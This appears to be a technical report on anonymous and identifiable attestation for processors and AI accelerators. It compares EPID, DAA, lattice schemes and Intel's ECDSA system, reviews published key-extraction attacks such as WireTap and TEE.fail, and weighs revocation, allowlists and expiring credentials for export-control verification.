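ShadowPath gives up more privacy than EPID. The issuer learns each credential's identifier at enrolment, so if it cooperates with a verifier, it can test identifiers against a proof until it finds the credential that produced it. Herbke and colleagues' privacy guarantee does not cover such cooperation. In return, the issuer can revoke a diverted chip using only the chip's enrolment record. The proofs also rely on public parameters from a setup ceremony, and anyone who kept the secrets from that ceremony could forge proofs.

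Neither this system nor Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's accumulator would withstand a quantum computer. A maker that expects its chips to face quantum attacks therefore can't replace the lattice proofs with the shorter 388-byte ones.

### Attesting once a day or at every job

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 accelerators each sends one report a day, and the revocation list holds 1,000 signatures. With Jeudy and Sanders's scheme, the reports would total 53 gigabytes a day, or about 5 megabits per second if the chips spread them evenly, which is a small load for a data centre. Even the 90 seconds of signing in Chen and colleagues' scheme would occupy each chip for only about a thousandth of the day.

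If each chip instead attests before every job, and a job starts every minute, the lattice reports add up to 76 terabytes a day, or about 7 gigabits per second. Sending that much data is possible inside a data centre but expensive if the verifier is a government office in another country. The 2024 scheme could not keep up, because a chip would need 90 seconds to sign each report and a new one would be due every 60 seconds.

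The chips also have to receive the list. Each entry in the lattice scheme contains three polynomials, each longer than the one the chip sends in reply, so 1,000 entries take more than 16 MB. This matters little if all customers share one list that changes once a day. If each customer keeps its own list, a chip may have to download a new one before each job.

In the lattice scheme, a chip could compute the small polynomials while it is idle, because they depend on the revocation list and on random values that the chip chooses, but not on the verifier's challenge. Only the zero-knowledge proof has to wait for the challenge. Computing the polynomials early would shorten the delay at the start of a job, but it would not make the report smaller.

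With ShadowPath's faster version, 10,000 chips attesting every minute would send about 6 gigabytes a day, and the verifier would need less than one processor core. Each chip would need about a third of a second per job to compute the proof if it were as fast as the test computer, and longer if it used a small security processor. The chip couldn't prepare the complete proof in advance, because the proof includes the verifier's fresh challenge.

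## Intel's move from EPID to identifiable ECDSA attestation

Intel had shut down the service that verified EPID reports from its processors by the time Jeudy and Sanders published their lattice version of EPID in 2026. SGX processors now attest with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), an ordinary signature method in which each signer has its own public key. Every report comes with a certificate that identifies the chip, so the owner loses the chip's anonymity, but a verifier can reject a revoked chip by looking up a serial number.

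### From 2018 to 2026

Intel ran EPID and ECDSA attestation side by side for more than six years. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), dated 9 December, presented the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), software tools that companies can use to build their own ECDSA verification services. At first the tools worked only on servers with Xeon E processors. Intel also opened an online service that supplies certificates for its processors. Intel (2018) had specified the format of these certificates and their revocation lists on 26 November.

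Owners of Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 processors could use either EPID or ECDSA attestation. Owners of third-generation Xeon Scalable processors could use only ECDSA. Intel explains that these chips do not support EPID, so its EPID service could not verify their reports.

Intel still listed both EPID and ECDSA on its attestation page in April 2024. According to Intel's *End of Life Announcement*, the company limited access to the development version of the EPID service from 29 September 2024. Intel discontinued the whole service on 2 April 2025.

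Intel then removed EPID from its software as well. In the release notes for version 2.28 of its SGX software for Linux, dated 5 March 2026, Intel (2026) reports removing the EPID library and the two enclaves that obtained EPID keys and signed with them. The matching developer kit dropped the functions programs used to request EPID reports and kept the ECDSA ones.

### How a report identifies the chip

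ECDSA attestation uses a chain of keys that starts with Intel and ends with the report:

1. Each processor has a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a 16-byte number that stays the same when the owner updates the firmware.
2. The processor derives a provisioning key from a secret in its hardware. The key is specific to that processor and to the security level of its firmware, and Intel lets only enclaves that it has signed use it.
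3. Intel issues a certificate for the public half of the provisioning key.
4. An enclave on the processor creates an ECDSA attestation key. A second enclave endorses this key by signing a statement about it with the provisioning key.
5. To attest, the first enclave signs the report with the attestation key and attaches the endorsement and the certificate.

Intel can issue the certificate because it knows the secret from which the provisioning key is derived, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation for a system that analyses confidential data. Intel could therefore presumably compute a chip's private provisioning key and sign in the chip's name, whereas it could not read the secrets behind SGX's EPID keys. Verifiers always had to trust Intel not to certify an invented chip, but now the owner of a real chip also has to trust Intel not to frame the chip with forged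 signatures.

Intel (2020) specifies what the certificate contains:

| Part of the certificate | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Serial number | Which certificate this is |
| PPID | Which processor, or which multi-processor server, made the report |
| Security version numbers | Which security updates the machine has, for 16 SGX components and some others |
| Model code | The processor's family, model, revision and any custom variant |
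| Server details (multi-processor servers only) | Which assembled server it is, and a few of its settings |

The certificate does not name the owner. The name field has the same text, "Intel SGX PCK Certificate", in every certificate.

### What each party learns

Every verifier receives the whole certificate, including the PPID, which is always the same for a given chip. The customers of a cloud company can therefore work out the size and make-up of its fleet, and two of them can tell whether they used the same server. The certificate does not name the cloud company, but its customers know whose machines they are renting.

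The cloud company, or any other operator, already knows its own machines. According to Intel's 2019 *Orientation Guide*, the operator runs a tool on each server that collects the data needed to request a certificate. The operator then fetches the certificates from Intel through a proxy and stores them in a cache on its own network, together with the revocation lists and security data. If customers also use this cache to verify reports, the operator can see when they use it.

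Intel receives a chip's PPID in encrypted form when someone requests a certificate for the chip, so it learns which processors people are preparing for attestation. In 2019 the requester also had to register and send an access key with the request, but this is now optional according to Intel's current documentation. Once the operator has stored the certificate and lists, verification does not require contacting Intel.

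Under EPID, Intel's attestation service received every report but could not tell which processor had made an unlinkable one. Under ECDSA, Intel can identify the processors but does not need to see their reports. However, companies that use Trust Authority, a verification service Intel sells, still send their reports to Intel, and these reports now identify the chip.

### Revoking one chip

To revoke a chip, Intel puts the serial number of its certificate on an ordinary certificate revocation list. It publishes one list for single-processor machines and another for multi-processor servers. A verifier can get the lists from the operator's cache, but a dishonest operator could withhold a new list until the old one expires, so a suspicious verifier should fetch the lists directly from Intel.

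Checking an ECDSA report takes about eight exponentiations, because the verifier checks four signatures at about two exponentiations each. These are the attestation key's signature on the report, the provisioning key's signature on the endorsement, and two more that connect the certificate to Intel's root key. Looking up the serial number in the revocation list adds almost nothing, however long the list is, and the chip does no extra work and never receives the list. With 1,000 signatures on an EPID revocation list, the verifier would need about 2,000 extra exponentiations per report and the chip about 3,000, even in Brickell and Li's faster version of 2010.

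ECDSA also makes a stolen provisioning key easier to notice, because every report that relies on the key carries the same certificate. If a verifier sees what appears to be one server attesting from several countries at once, it can block that server's PPID without waiting for Intel. It can also share the PPID with other verifiers. Sharing a DAA pseudonym would not help them, because the pseudonym is tied to the first verifier's basename.

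A diverted chip can be revoked this way without anyone extracting its key. Investigators who have seen a report from the chip can take the certificate's serial number from it. If they have only a shipping record, they need Intel to match the number printed on the processor to its certificate, which Intel can do if it recorded which secret went into which processor.

Revoking a chip may take more than one entry on the revocation list, because the provisioning key changes with the firmware's security level and Intel issues a separate certificate for each level. If a chip has certificates for five levels, Intel has to list all five serial numbers and refuse to issue a sixth certificate. Otherwise the chip's new holder could use a certificate for another level, although a strict verifier would reject the older levels as out of date.

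According to Intel's guide to multi-processor servers, the processors in such a server generate a shared set of keys when someone first assembles and starts the machine. The owner then registers the server with Intel, which checks each processor's certificate in its database. If Intel has revoked any of these certificates, it refuses the registration. The server can still run SGX enclaves, but it cannot attest.

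The owner can also perform a factory reset, which erases the shared keys and gives the server a new identity. This is useful when a company sells old equipment, because verifiers can't use the PPID to connect the buyer's reports with the seller's. But a smuggler could also reset a server and register it again if Intel revokes only its certificate. If Intel revokes only the individual processors, the smuggler can skip the reset and keep using the existing certificate, which is valid for about seven years from issue. To exclude the server reliably, Intel has to revoke both the certificate and the processors.

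### Marking a whole class of chips as out of date

Intel publishes a signed table for each processor model that gives the status of each security level, so it does not have to revoke every chip individually when researchers find a flaw in a model. The verifier compares the version numbers in the chip's certificate with the table to find the chip's status. The blockchain project Oasis distinguishes eight statuses in its code, including up to date, out of date and revoked.

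Suppose a certificate shows version 5 for one component, and Intel's new table requires version 6. Every chip of that model still on version 5 is now out of date, including those of careful owners who have not had time to update. Once an owner installs the update and gets a new certificate, the chip passes again. Because the provisioning key changes with the security level, a verifier that rejects the old level also rejects keys that attackers extracted at that level.

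Verifiers can choose how quickly they apply a new table. In its design guide for the cache, Intel (2023) describes an early version, usually available on the day the flaw becomes public, and a default standard version that typically follows about six weeks later. The delay gives operators time to update their servers, but until it ends, a verifier with the default setting still accepts machines with a publicly known flaw.

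A new table does not flag a diverted chip if its holder has installed the update, but the holder also needs a certificate for the new security level, which nobody can have downloaded in advance. The holder must get it from Intel, directly or through someone else, and Intel can refuse to issue it if it knows by then that the chip was diverted. This opportunity arises only when Intel discovers a flaw serious enough to require an update.

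### The reasons Intel gave

Intel gave one set of reasons for introducing ECDSA attestation and another for closing the EPID service. In 2018 it wrote that large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation systems. The *Orientation Guide* of 2019 lists four limitations that the new tools address:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where they cannot reach internet services while programs are running.
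- Some do not want to leave decisions about trust to an outside party.
- Some distributed applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, work better without a single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy.

On its current attestation page, Intel recommends ECDSA to companies that need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted." Intel does not say who forbids anonymity or how common such rules are.

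In its 2024 announcement, Intel gave different reasons for the closure. Many products that used EPID had reached or were nearing the end of their servicing period, and Intel had decided to concentrate on newer products, which supported only ECDSA.

None of these explanations mentions revocation. The closest evidence is in the documentation for the old service, where Intel says that the linkable mode of EPID "is preferred to protect against compromise". Intel thus considered some loss of privacy worthwhile for security, but its recommendation of a setting within EPID does not show that difficulties with revocation led it to abandon the scheme.

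### Whether data centres rejected anonymity

One could read EPID's retirement as proof that data centres do not want anonymous attestation. Intel says some data centres cannot allow it, and the company left EPID out of its larger server processors. Operators have good reason to want identifiable machines, since they have to know which server is faulty or needs an update. Cloud customers may also want proof that their data is on the machine they paid for.

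However, three of the four limitations in the 2019 guide concern where verification happens and who does it, and addressing them does not require identifiable chips. Intel's own EPID software kit let verifiers check signatures on their own computers. *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX*, a white paper by Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, also presents the new tools as a way for outsiders to build their own attestation systems. According to Intel's summary of the white paper, these systems can use classical algorithms such as ECDSA or RSA. Companies already have software for these algorithms, so Intel may have chosen ECDSA partly because it was simpler.

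Customers' adoption of ECDSA does not show whether they wanted identifiable chips, because for SGX, Intel offered anonymity only with its own verification service and local verification only with identifiable chips. A data centre that switched to ECDSA may have wanted identification, or it may have accepted it in order to do its own verification. Buyers of third-generation Xeon Scalable processors had to use ECDSA. On Intel's forum, Armin, a user of the EPID service, asked whether it would also work with these processors and remarked in passing that ECDSA meant losing some privacy guarantees. This shows only that at least one customer saw the lack of anonymity as a drawback.

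The other reading is that a vendor-run service, mainly for personal computers, lost its market. Intel's 2024 announcement supports this, since it refers to the age of the products. Intel had built the service to protect users' privacy, which matters most on a machine that belongs to one person. Demand has also moved to servers. For instance, Fedora's *Intel SGX Software Stack* (2025), a proposal to add Intel's software to Fedora Linux, concentrates on attesting confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts.

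This reading also leaves some facts unexplained. Some Xeon E server processors supported EPID too, so the service was not only for personal computers. Customers also still wanted the vendor to verify reports for them. In 2018 Intel wrote that it did not intend to build an ECDSA verification service "at this time", but by 2024 Trust Authority was the first alternative it recommended to users of the EPID service.

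Intel's registration records could help decide between the two readings, because each company that registered for the EPID service had to choose linkable or unlinkable reports. If data-centre companies usually chose linkable reports, they probably had little use for anonymity, though some may have just followed Intel's recommendation. If many chose unlinkable reports and kept using them until the service closed, that would support the second reading. Figures for the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 would be less useful, because operators that chose ECDSA on those chips also got local verification. The clearest test would be to offer operators anonymous attestation that they could verify themselves and see how many preferred it to ECDSA.

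The available evidence seems to favour the second reading. Intel's statements show that anonymity was unacceptable in some data centres, but not that most objected to it. An operator that insists on identifying its own servers may still want to hide the size of its fleet from others, so the end of EPID does not prove that AI companies would reject anonymous attestation.

### The privacy that remains under ECDSA

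The operator's cache can keep some information from Intel, depending on how the operator sets it up. If the operator downloads all the certificates when it installs its servers, Intel does not learn when the servers attest or to whom. The first version of Intel's sample software had to fetch certificates over the internet while programs were running. The 2023 design includes a mode in which the cache contacts Intel only when a server first requests something the cache does not have, so Intel learns roughly when that server started attesting.

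Intel also restricts which software on a machine can read the PPID. Originally Intel decided which enclaves could run, partly to prevent abuse of the identifier where privacy matters. ECDSA attestation requires Flexible Launch Control, a feature that gives this decision to the machine's owner, so a careful owner can stop an untrusted program from collecting the PPID. The PPID is also encrypted on its way to Intel, which hides it from anyone who intercepts the request.

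These controls do not hide the chip's identity from a verifier, because the certificate attached to each report contains the PPID in readable form. To hide it, the owner needs an intermediary that checks the full report and passes on only the result. The cloud company could do this itself, but then customers would have to trust its account of the state of its own servers, which attestation is supposed to make unnecessary. An independent intermediary would avoid this problem and could still refuse revoked chips, but it would have the same drawbacks as the Privacy CA that the Trusted Computing Group first adopted for TPMs.

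## Attestation keys extracted from processors, 2018 to 2025

Between 2018 and 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors under both of Intel's attestation systems. Foreshadow (2018) and SGAxe (2020) obtained anonymous EPID keys. WireTap and TEE.fail (both 2025) obtained keys tied to certificates that identify the chip. These cases allow a comparison of what Intel could do about a stolen key with and without anonymity. The comparison is imperfect because Intel could repair the earlier flaws with new firmware, whereas no firmware update stops the 2025 attacks, which require physical access to the machine.

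### What a stolen EPID key was good for

Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX, became public on 14 August 2018. According to Schneier's *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX*, an attacker could use it to read memory that SGX was supposed to protect and extract the machine's private attestation key. The attacker could then use that key to pass off unprotected memory as memory secured by SGX, according to Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Chips' List of Security Flaws Grows (Updated)* adds that attackers could trick users into sending private data to these fake enclaves.

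SGAxe followed in June 2020. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2020), said it made SGX-based copy protection useless because an attacker could easily recover any secret that a server sent to a customer's machine.

### Why one anonymous key threatens its whole group

Foreshadow warned that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all SGX machines, because nobody could link a report to its signer.

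Suppose a group contains 10,000 processors that each send one unlinkable report a day, and a thief who has one member's key sends 10,000 more each day. Half the reports are now forged. Even if the verifier knows about the theft, it can't tell which half, so it has to accept all the reports or reject them all. It has the same choice if the thief sends only one report a day.

EPID's lists of extracted keys and suspicious signatures were of little use against Foreshadow. Any attacker who controlled an unpatched machine might have extracted its key, so Intel couldn't know how many keys had been extracted. Listing the keys the researchers had extracted would have left any other extracted keys valid.

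### How Intel recovered

Intel's answer was to replace the keys of every updated machine and stop trusting the old ones. It calls this procedure Trusted Computing Base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the set of hardware, firmware and software parts that have to work correctly for the protection to hold. For EPID, recovery worked as follows:

1. Intel released firmware that fixed the flaw and had a higher security version number.
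2. The owner installed it, usually after the computer's maker had adapted it.
3. The processor used its provisioning key to prove to Intel that it was genuine and up to date, and enrolled in a new EPID group with a new key.
4. Intel's attestation service marked the old group as out of date or stopped accepting it.

Anati presented the enrolment step in *SGX TCB Recovery* (2016), two years before Foreshadow. The procedure relies on keeping the provisioning key separate from the EPID key. A thief who has only an old EPID key can't obtain a new one, because he can't prove that he has an updated processor.

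After the Foreshadow attack, Intel raised the security version number and invalidated the old EPID group at its attestation service, according to Anjuna, which sells enclave software. The Hacker News reports that after the SGAxe attack, Intel announced a recovery that would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys.

Neither account mentions an individual key on a revocation list. Intel may have listed some without announcing it, but those entries would have had no further effect once it revoked the whole group. EPID's methods for excluding a single anonymous chip therefore seem to have played little part in Intel's response to the best-known thefts of EPID keys. Intel used group revocation, which it had expected to be rare, according to its documentation.

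Recovery became routine. From 2018 to 2020, Intel wrote a separate attestation document for each recovery. In April 2021, it began listing all recoveries, past and new, in one table, according to the revision history of Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details*.

### What recovery cost, and what it could not repair

Intel can carry out a recovery without knowing which keys have leaked, as long as it knows which firmware versions are vulnerable, but honest owners then have to update their machines. In its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel tells all relevant parties to deploy the updates, and an owner may fail attestation if the computer maker is slow to supply new firmware.

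Intel allows a grace period before it invalidates old keys, which also helps attackers who have extracted them. In January 2020, Intel sent computer makers the fix underlying its response to SGAxe, but in June it still had to invalidate the old keys. An attacker who extracted a key in January could have kept using it for months.

Anjuna advised customers to re-encrypt stored data with keys available only to updated enclaves, since an attacker might otherwise restore the old firmware and read the data.

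Owners lost little privacy, because a processor was as anonymous in its new group as in its old one once enough others had joined. The first owners to update would have been in a small group, and their reports would have revealed that they had updated early.

However, recovery works only if the secret built into the processor remains safe. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel chip, including the one that enables attestation. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* concludes that SGX's other layers of defence kept it secure, and that most users didn't need to do anything. But an attacker who obtained everything needed to derive a chip's provisioning keys could also derive the key for the next firmware version. Intel would then have to revoke that chip, because a recovery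 would not shut the attacker out.

### The keys extracted in 2025

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX in third-generation Xeon servers, on 30 September 2025. They obtained an SGX attestation key from a machine in "fully trusted status", according to SecurityWeek, so a verifier could not have rejected the machine for running old firmware.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the researchers used the key to forge reports that passed Intel's own verification software. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for protected areas such as SGX enclaves.) The researchers used one forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received its consensus seed, a secret that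 the network gives to machines it has accepted as trustworthy.

A month later, on 28 October, the same group published TEE.fail. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), this work extends WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. These chips also offer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect whole virtual machines instead of single programs. The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and it still received Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate". Anyone holding an extracted key can therefore claim to be running any software they choose on a fully updated machine.

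The Hacker News (2025) describes the extraction of signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on a machine with SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. These keys belong to software that a customer runs, and someone who held them could impersonate that software. An AMD chip uses a different key to prove that it is genuine.

TEE.fail attacked the server's main processor, but it also affected NVIDIA's accelerators. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on that processor, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack therefore "also breaks GPU attestation". An overseer can trust an accelerator's report in this arrangement only if it can exclude compromised processors as well as compromised accelerators.

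When it reported on TEE.fail in October 2025, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### What the vendors said

Intel said in response to WireTap that its memory encryption does not protect against attacks of this kind. It acknowledged that they could expose SGX attestation keys but did not plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel pointed to an extra protection in newer processors against Battering RAM, a related physical attack, but named none against WireTap. After TEE.fail, it said its position had not changed.

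AMD said the same about SEV-SNP and planned no mitigations. It had responded similarly in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack that required access to the motherboard.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published on 11 August 2026, describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD again considered the attack outside its threat model but supplied updates, the first in November 2025. For EPYC 7003 processors, the update did not change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier that checks only that number can't distinguish an updated machine from a vulnerable one. AMD lists a separate status bit for its server processors, presumably so that verifiers can check for the update.

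NVIDIA had advertised more protection than Intel or AMD claimed to provide. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its security protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". That promise was hard to keep because NVIDIA's system depended on processors whose makers excluded physical attacks from their security claims. The article reports that more than a dozen other organisations gave similar assurances that were confusing, misleading or false.

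The same article quotes Moore, a security specialist with more than thirty years of experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD could simply declare physical access out of scope. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. The exclusion is much less reasonable when the verifier's opponent owns the machine. An export-control office that relies on reports from a smuggled chip would face such an opponent, because the smuggler can keep the chip in his own building.

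### Whether Intel revoked anything

Intel did not say in either of its 2025 statements that it had revoked a certificate. It could have added the researchers' machines to its revocation list, and may have done so quietly, but this would have stopped only forgeries made with those machines' keys. Anyone else with a suitable server and about $1,000 of equipment could still have produced a forgery with a different key.

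A TCB recovery would also have had a limited effect. It would have shut out a thief who had copied a key and no longer had access to the machine, but one who still had the machine could have installed the update and extracted the new key. Extraction took about 15 minutes in the TEE.fail attack.

In a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked which recovery methods the company supported after the theft of a provisioning key, how long they took, and when verifiers would start rejecting the old key. He pointed out that someone could have extracted the key months or years before a second-hand processor reached its present owner, in which case locking the server in a secure room afterwards would not help. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

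A factory reset would partly solve the problem of copied keys on multi-processor servers. The buyer of a used server could reset it, register it again and ask Intel to revoke the old certificate. Without that revocation, anyone who had copied the old keys could keep signing with them. The buyer would also have to trust that nobody had obtained the deeper secrets in the processors.

### How far identification helps

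A certificate doesn't make a stolen key harder to use, but it makes careless use easier to notice and much cheaper to stop.

| Situation | Unlinkable EPID key | Key with an identifying certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Many people use copies of one key | Nobody can tell that the reports share a key | One certificate turns up in many places |
| A verifier catches one forged report | Every other chip in the group must prove that it didn't sign it | The verifier blocks one certificate, and other chips do nothing |
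| A thief uses the key rarely and alone | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| An owner forges reports about his own machine | Nobody notices | The certificate fits the machine, so nobody notices |

A verifier can block a certificate only after someone detects a forgery, and a forged report with a valid signature and plausible measurements looks the same as one from a genuine enclave. A thief can send all his reports from one address so that one server does not appear to be attesting from several countries. He can also use a different machine's key for each large customer, so that no verifier sees the same certificate too often.

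Even a careful comparison of addresses will not catch a dishonest owner. Suppose a company has promised to run only approved AI training software on its server. It extracts the server's key, trains something else, and signs reports that list the approved software. The reports come from the right address at the right times and carry the certificate of a server the company owns. An inspector would need evidence from another source, such as electricity use or a site visit, before the certificate became useful.

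Unlinkable reports would make it harder to exclude the server once the inspector had discovered this fraud, but would not make the fraud easier to commit.

### Allowlists of known machines

Since verifiers could not detect quiet forgeries, some of them stopped accepting every genuine chip that was not on a blacklist and began to accept only machines on a list of known ones. WireTap had recommended something similar, that networks require further permission before anyone can join as a trusted machine.

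According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail already had controls on which machines could join or added them afterwards. Secret Network, for instance, lets machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Azure signs a statement that they are its own. Other machines must be on a whitelist or win a vote of the network's members.

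Allowlists work only when an attestation report identifies its machine, or at least the machine's operator. Intel suggested the idea in its response to WireTap, writing that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Three ways to do this have since appeared.

Google now runs a public registry of the processors in its TDX servers. A verifier takes the PPID, the processor's fixed identifier, from a report's certificate and looks it up in the registry to check whether the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots, a research organisation that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added this check to its verification software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* also shows customers how to check which cloud instance a report came from.

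An outsider can't easily list Google's servers this way, because a PPID is 16 bytes long and nobody could guess many valid ones. But anyone who has collected PPIDs from old reports can now identify which ones belong to Google. Google also receives the request, so it can presumably see which of its machines somebody is checking and when.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format in which any data-centre operator, or somebody acting for it, could sign a statement that the machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. A verifier compares that identifier with the one in the machine's attestation report, without having to ask the operator each time.

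In the draft, Bronk and colleagues warn that the identifier can be used to track a machine from one report to the next, and that everyone who receives the endorsement learns who owns the machine. Customers could already use Intel's certificates to count a cloud company's machines, but endorsements also let them prove to others who owns those machines.

The draft defines no way to revoke a single endorsement within the scheme, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. Operators can set a shorter period. They can also use a separate authority to sign the endorsements for each fleet or batch. Revoking that authority cancels every endorsement it signed, much as EPID's group revocation excludes a whole group.

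A factory reset is supposed to help after a theft because it gives the machine a new identifier that no old endorsement matches. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that forgeries under the old identity will then fail against current endorsements. This is true if the verifier requires a current endorsement. Otherwise, a thief with the old key and a copy of the old endorsement can still present them together. The two match, and they remain valid until the endorsement expires or someone revokes either the old certificate or the endorsement's signing authority.

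An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to check machines in person. Its members include Secret Network, Phala, Flashbots and Oasis (iExec, *Proof of Cloud*). At its first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb for inclusion in a registry (zkVerify, 2025). At that rate, 10,000 servers would need 2,000 ceremonies. The method doesn't require a cloud company to sign anything, but the registry again reveals where each machine belongs.

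### What an allowlist misses

An allowlist blocks forgeries made with a key from an unlisted processor, but not those made with a key from a listed machine. A dishonest data centre employee could extract such a key. A previous owner could also use one extracted before the sale, if nobody had replaced it since.

The list can also be wrong about where a machine is. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of its data centre. The machine would keep its identifier and continue to pass the check until the endorsement expired or the operator corrected its inventory. Until the endorsement expires, an allowlist therefore excludes a diverted AI chip only if the operator that lost or sold it reports that it is gone. An operator involved in the smuggling has a strong incentive not to report it.

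An operator could in principle keep more privacy than these designs allow if its machines formed their own anonymous group, limited to machines that an inspector has seen. A report would then show that it came from one of the operator's approved machines without showing which one, and a key from a processor outside the group would be useless. But if someone stole a key from inside the group, the verifier would face the same problem Intel did after Foreshadow, and would have to either accept the forgeries or shut out the operator's whole fleet.

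## Credentials that expire: re-enrolment and operating licences for AI chips

A thief who copies a five-year ownership endorsement may be able to use it for years. An issuer can shorten that time by giving every chip a credential that lasts only days or weeks and not renewing the credentials of chips it distrusts. The issuer needs only a chip's serial number to refuse renewal, even if the chip's key has never left the hardware. It doesn't have to publish a revocation list, and honest chips don't have to prove they are not on one. But every honest chip has to keep obtaining new credentials.

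Verifiers reject a chip's reports once its attestation credential has expired, but the chip can still compute. If its operating licence expires, the chip's own firmware stops it or slows it down, which would affect even a smuggler who never has to show anyone a report.

### How long a refused chip stays valid

Suppose a million chips each renew every seven days, at evenly spread times. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the issuer handles about 1.65 renewals a second. If it comes to distrust a chip at a random moment, the chip's credential has 3.5 days left on average and seven at most. Shorter periods reduce the delay and increase the traffic in proportion:

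| Credential lasts | Renewals per second | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.06 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Seven days | 1.65 | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| One day | 11.6 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One hour | 278 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Computation is unlikely to be a problem, even at 278 renewals a second, but short periods make honest chips depend more on reaching the issuer. With hourly credentials, a two-hour network fault would leave the whole fleet without valid credentials. Chips therefore have to renew somewhat early. If each renews a day before its weekly credential runs out, the average delay rises to four days and the traffic to 1.93 renewals a second.

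An issuer that can't wait for a credential to expire can put it on a revocation list, which stays short because entries are removed when the credentials they block expire. If the issuer revokes 2% of a million chips over a year, an EPID list would reach 20,000 entries without expiry, but would hold about 385 if credentials lasted a week. In the original EPID scheme, if all the entries were signatures, this would reduce each chip's work per report from 120,000 exponentiations to about 2,300. However, the issuer must also be able to stop revoked chips from renewing their credentials, which is harder if it has only their signatures.

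### Moving honest chips to a new group

Brickell and Li propose moving unrevoked members to a new group once a revocation list grows too long, which is an occasional form of renewal. Shepherd and colleagues describe a regular form that Chen and Li discussed for TPM 2.0. The issuer periodically changes its public key, and only signers it has not revoked can update their credentials to match. A revoked chip can still sign under the old key, but verifiers no longer accept those signatures.

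The issuer can keep its secret key when it changes the public one. In the original DAA scheme, for example, it could publish a new value of Z and keep the factors of n. If somebody has stolen the secret key, the issuer must replace it too, or the thief could issue credentials under the new public key.

If chips identify themselves when they renew, the issuer can refuse one by serial number, but it can't tell from a suspicious signature alone which chip to refuse. It could require each chip to prove at renewal that it didn't make the signature, but failing would identify the chip as the signer, which is the kind of tracing that Brickell and Li wanted to prevent.

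Chips could instead renew anonymously. Each chip would prove that it belonged to the old group and was not on any revocation list, and the issuer would recertify its hidden secret without learning which chip it was. To refuse a chip by serial number, the issuer would then need a record from that chip's enrolment, like those in EPID's 2007 design, so that every other chip could prove the record was not its own. These proofs are slow, but with weekly renewal, a chip that attests every minute would make them once a week instead of 10,080 times.

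### Updating a credential without a new enrolment

Enrolment requires the chip and the issuer to exchange messages. In 2010, Jan Camenisch, Markulf Kohlweiss and Claudio Soriente proposed a more efficient method, in which one number in the credential encodes the period when it is valid. For each new period, the issuer computes a small update for every credential it still trusts and posts the updates on a public board. Holders download their updates and prove to verifiers that their credentials are current. To revoke a credential, the issuer stops posting updates for it.

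A simplified version for DAA adds a week number t and another public value T to the credential equation:

A^e · R^f · S^v · T^t = Z (mod n)

In a toy example with n = 55, T = 4 and Z = 49, the chip's hidden part, R^f · S^v, is 16. The issuer saw this 16 at enrolment but couldn't work out f from it if the numbers were realistically large.

- For week 1, the issuer picks e = 3 and computes A = 31. The credential is valid because 31^3 leaves 36, and 36 × 16 × 4 = 2,304, which leaves 49.
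- For week 2, it picks e = 7 and computes A = 14. Now 14^7 leaves 9, and 9 × 16 × 4^2 is again 2,304.

Only someone who knows the factors of n can compute these values of A. The chip keeps the same secrets and replaces only A and e. The issuer has to change e every week. If e stayed the same, the chip could square the A for week 2, divide the result by the A for week 1 and obtain a valid A for week 3.

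In the original DAA scheme, n is 2,048 bits long, so each A takes 256 bytes and the board for a million chips would take at least 256 megabytes a week. A data centre could download all of it and pass each chip its own update, so the issuer wouldn't learn which chips were in use.

### What renewals reveal

When a chip identifies itself to renew its credential, the issuer learns which chip renewed and when. The issuer need not be able to link the chip's later reports to that renewal, because the chip re-randomises its credential before each use. A verifier needs to learn only that the credential is valid for the current week.

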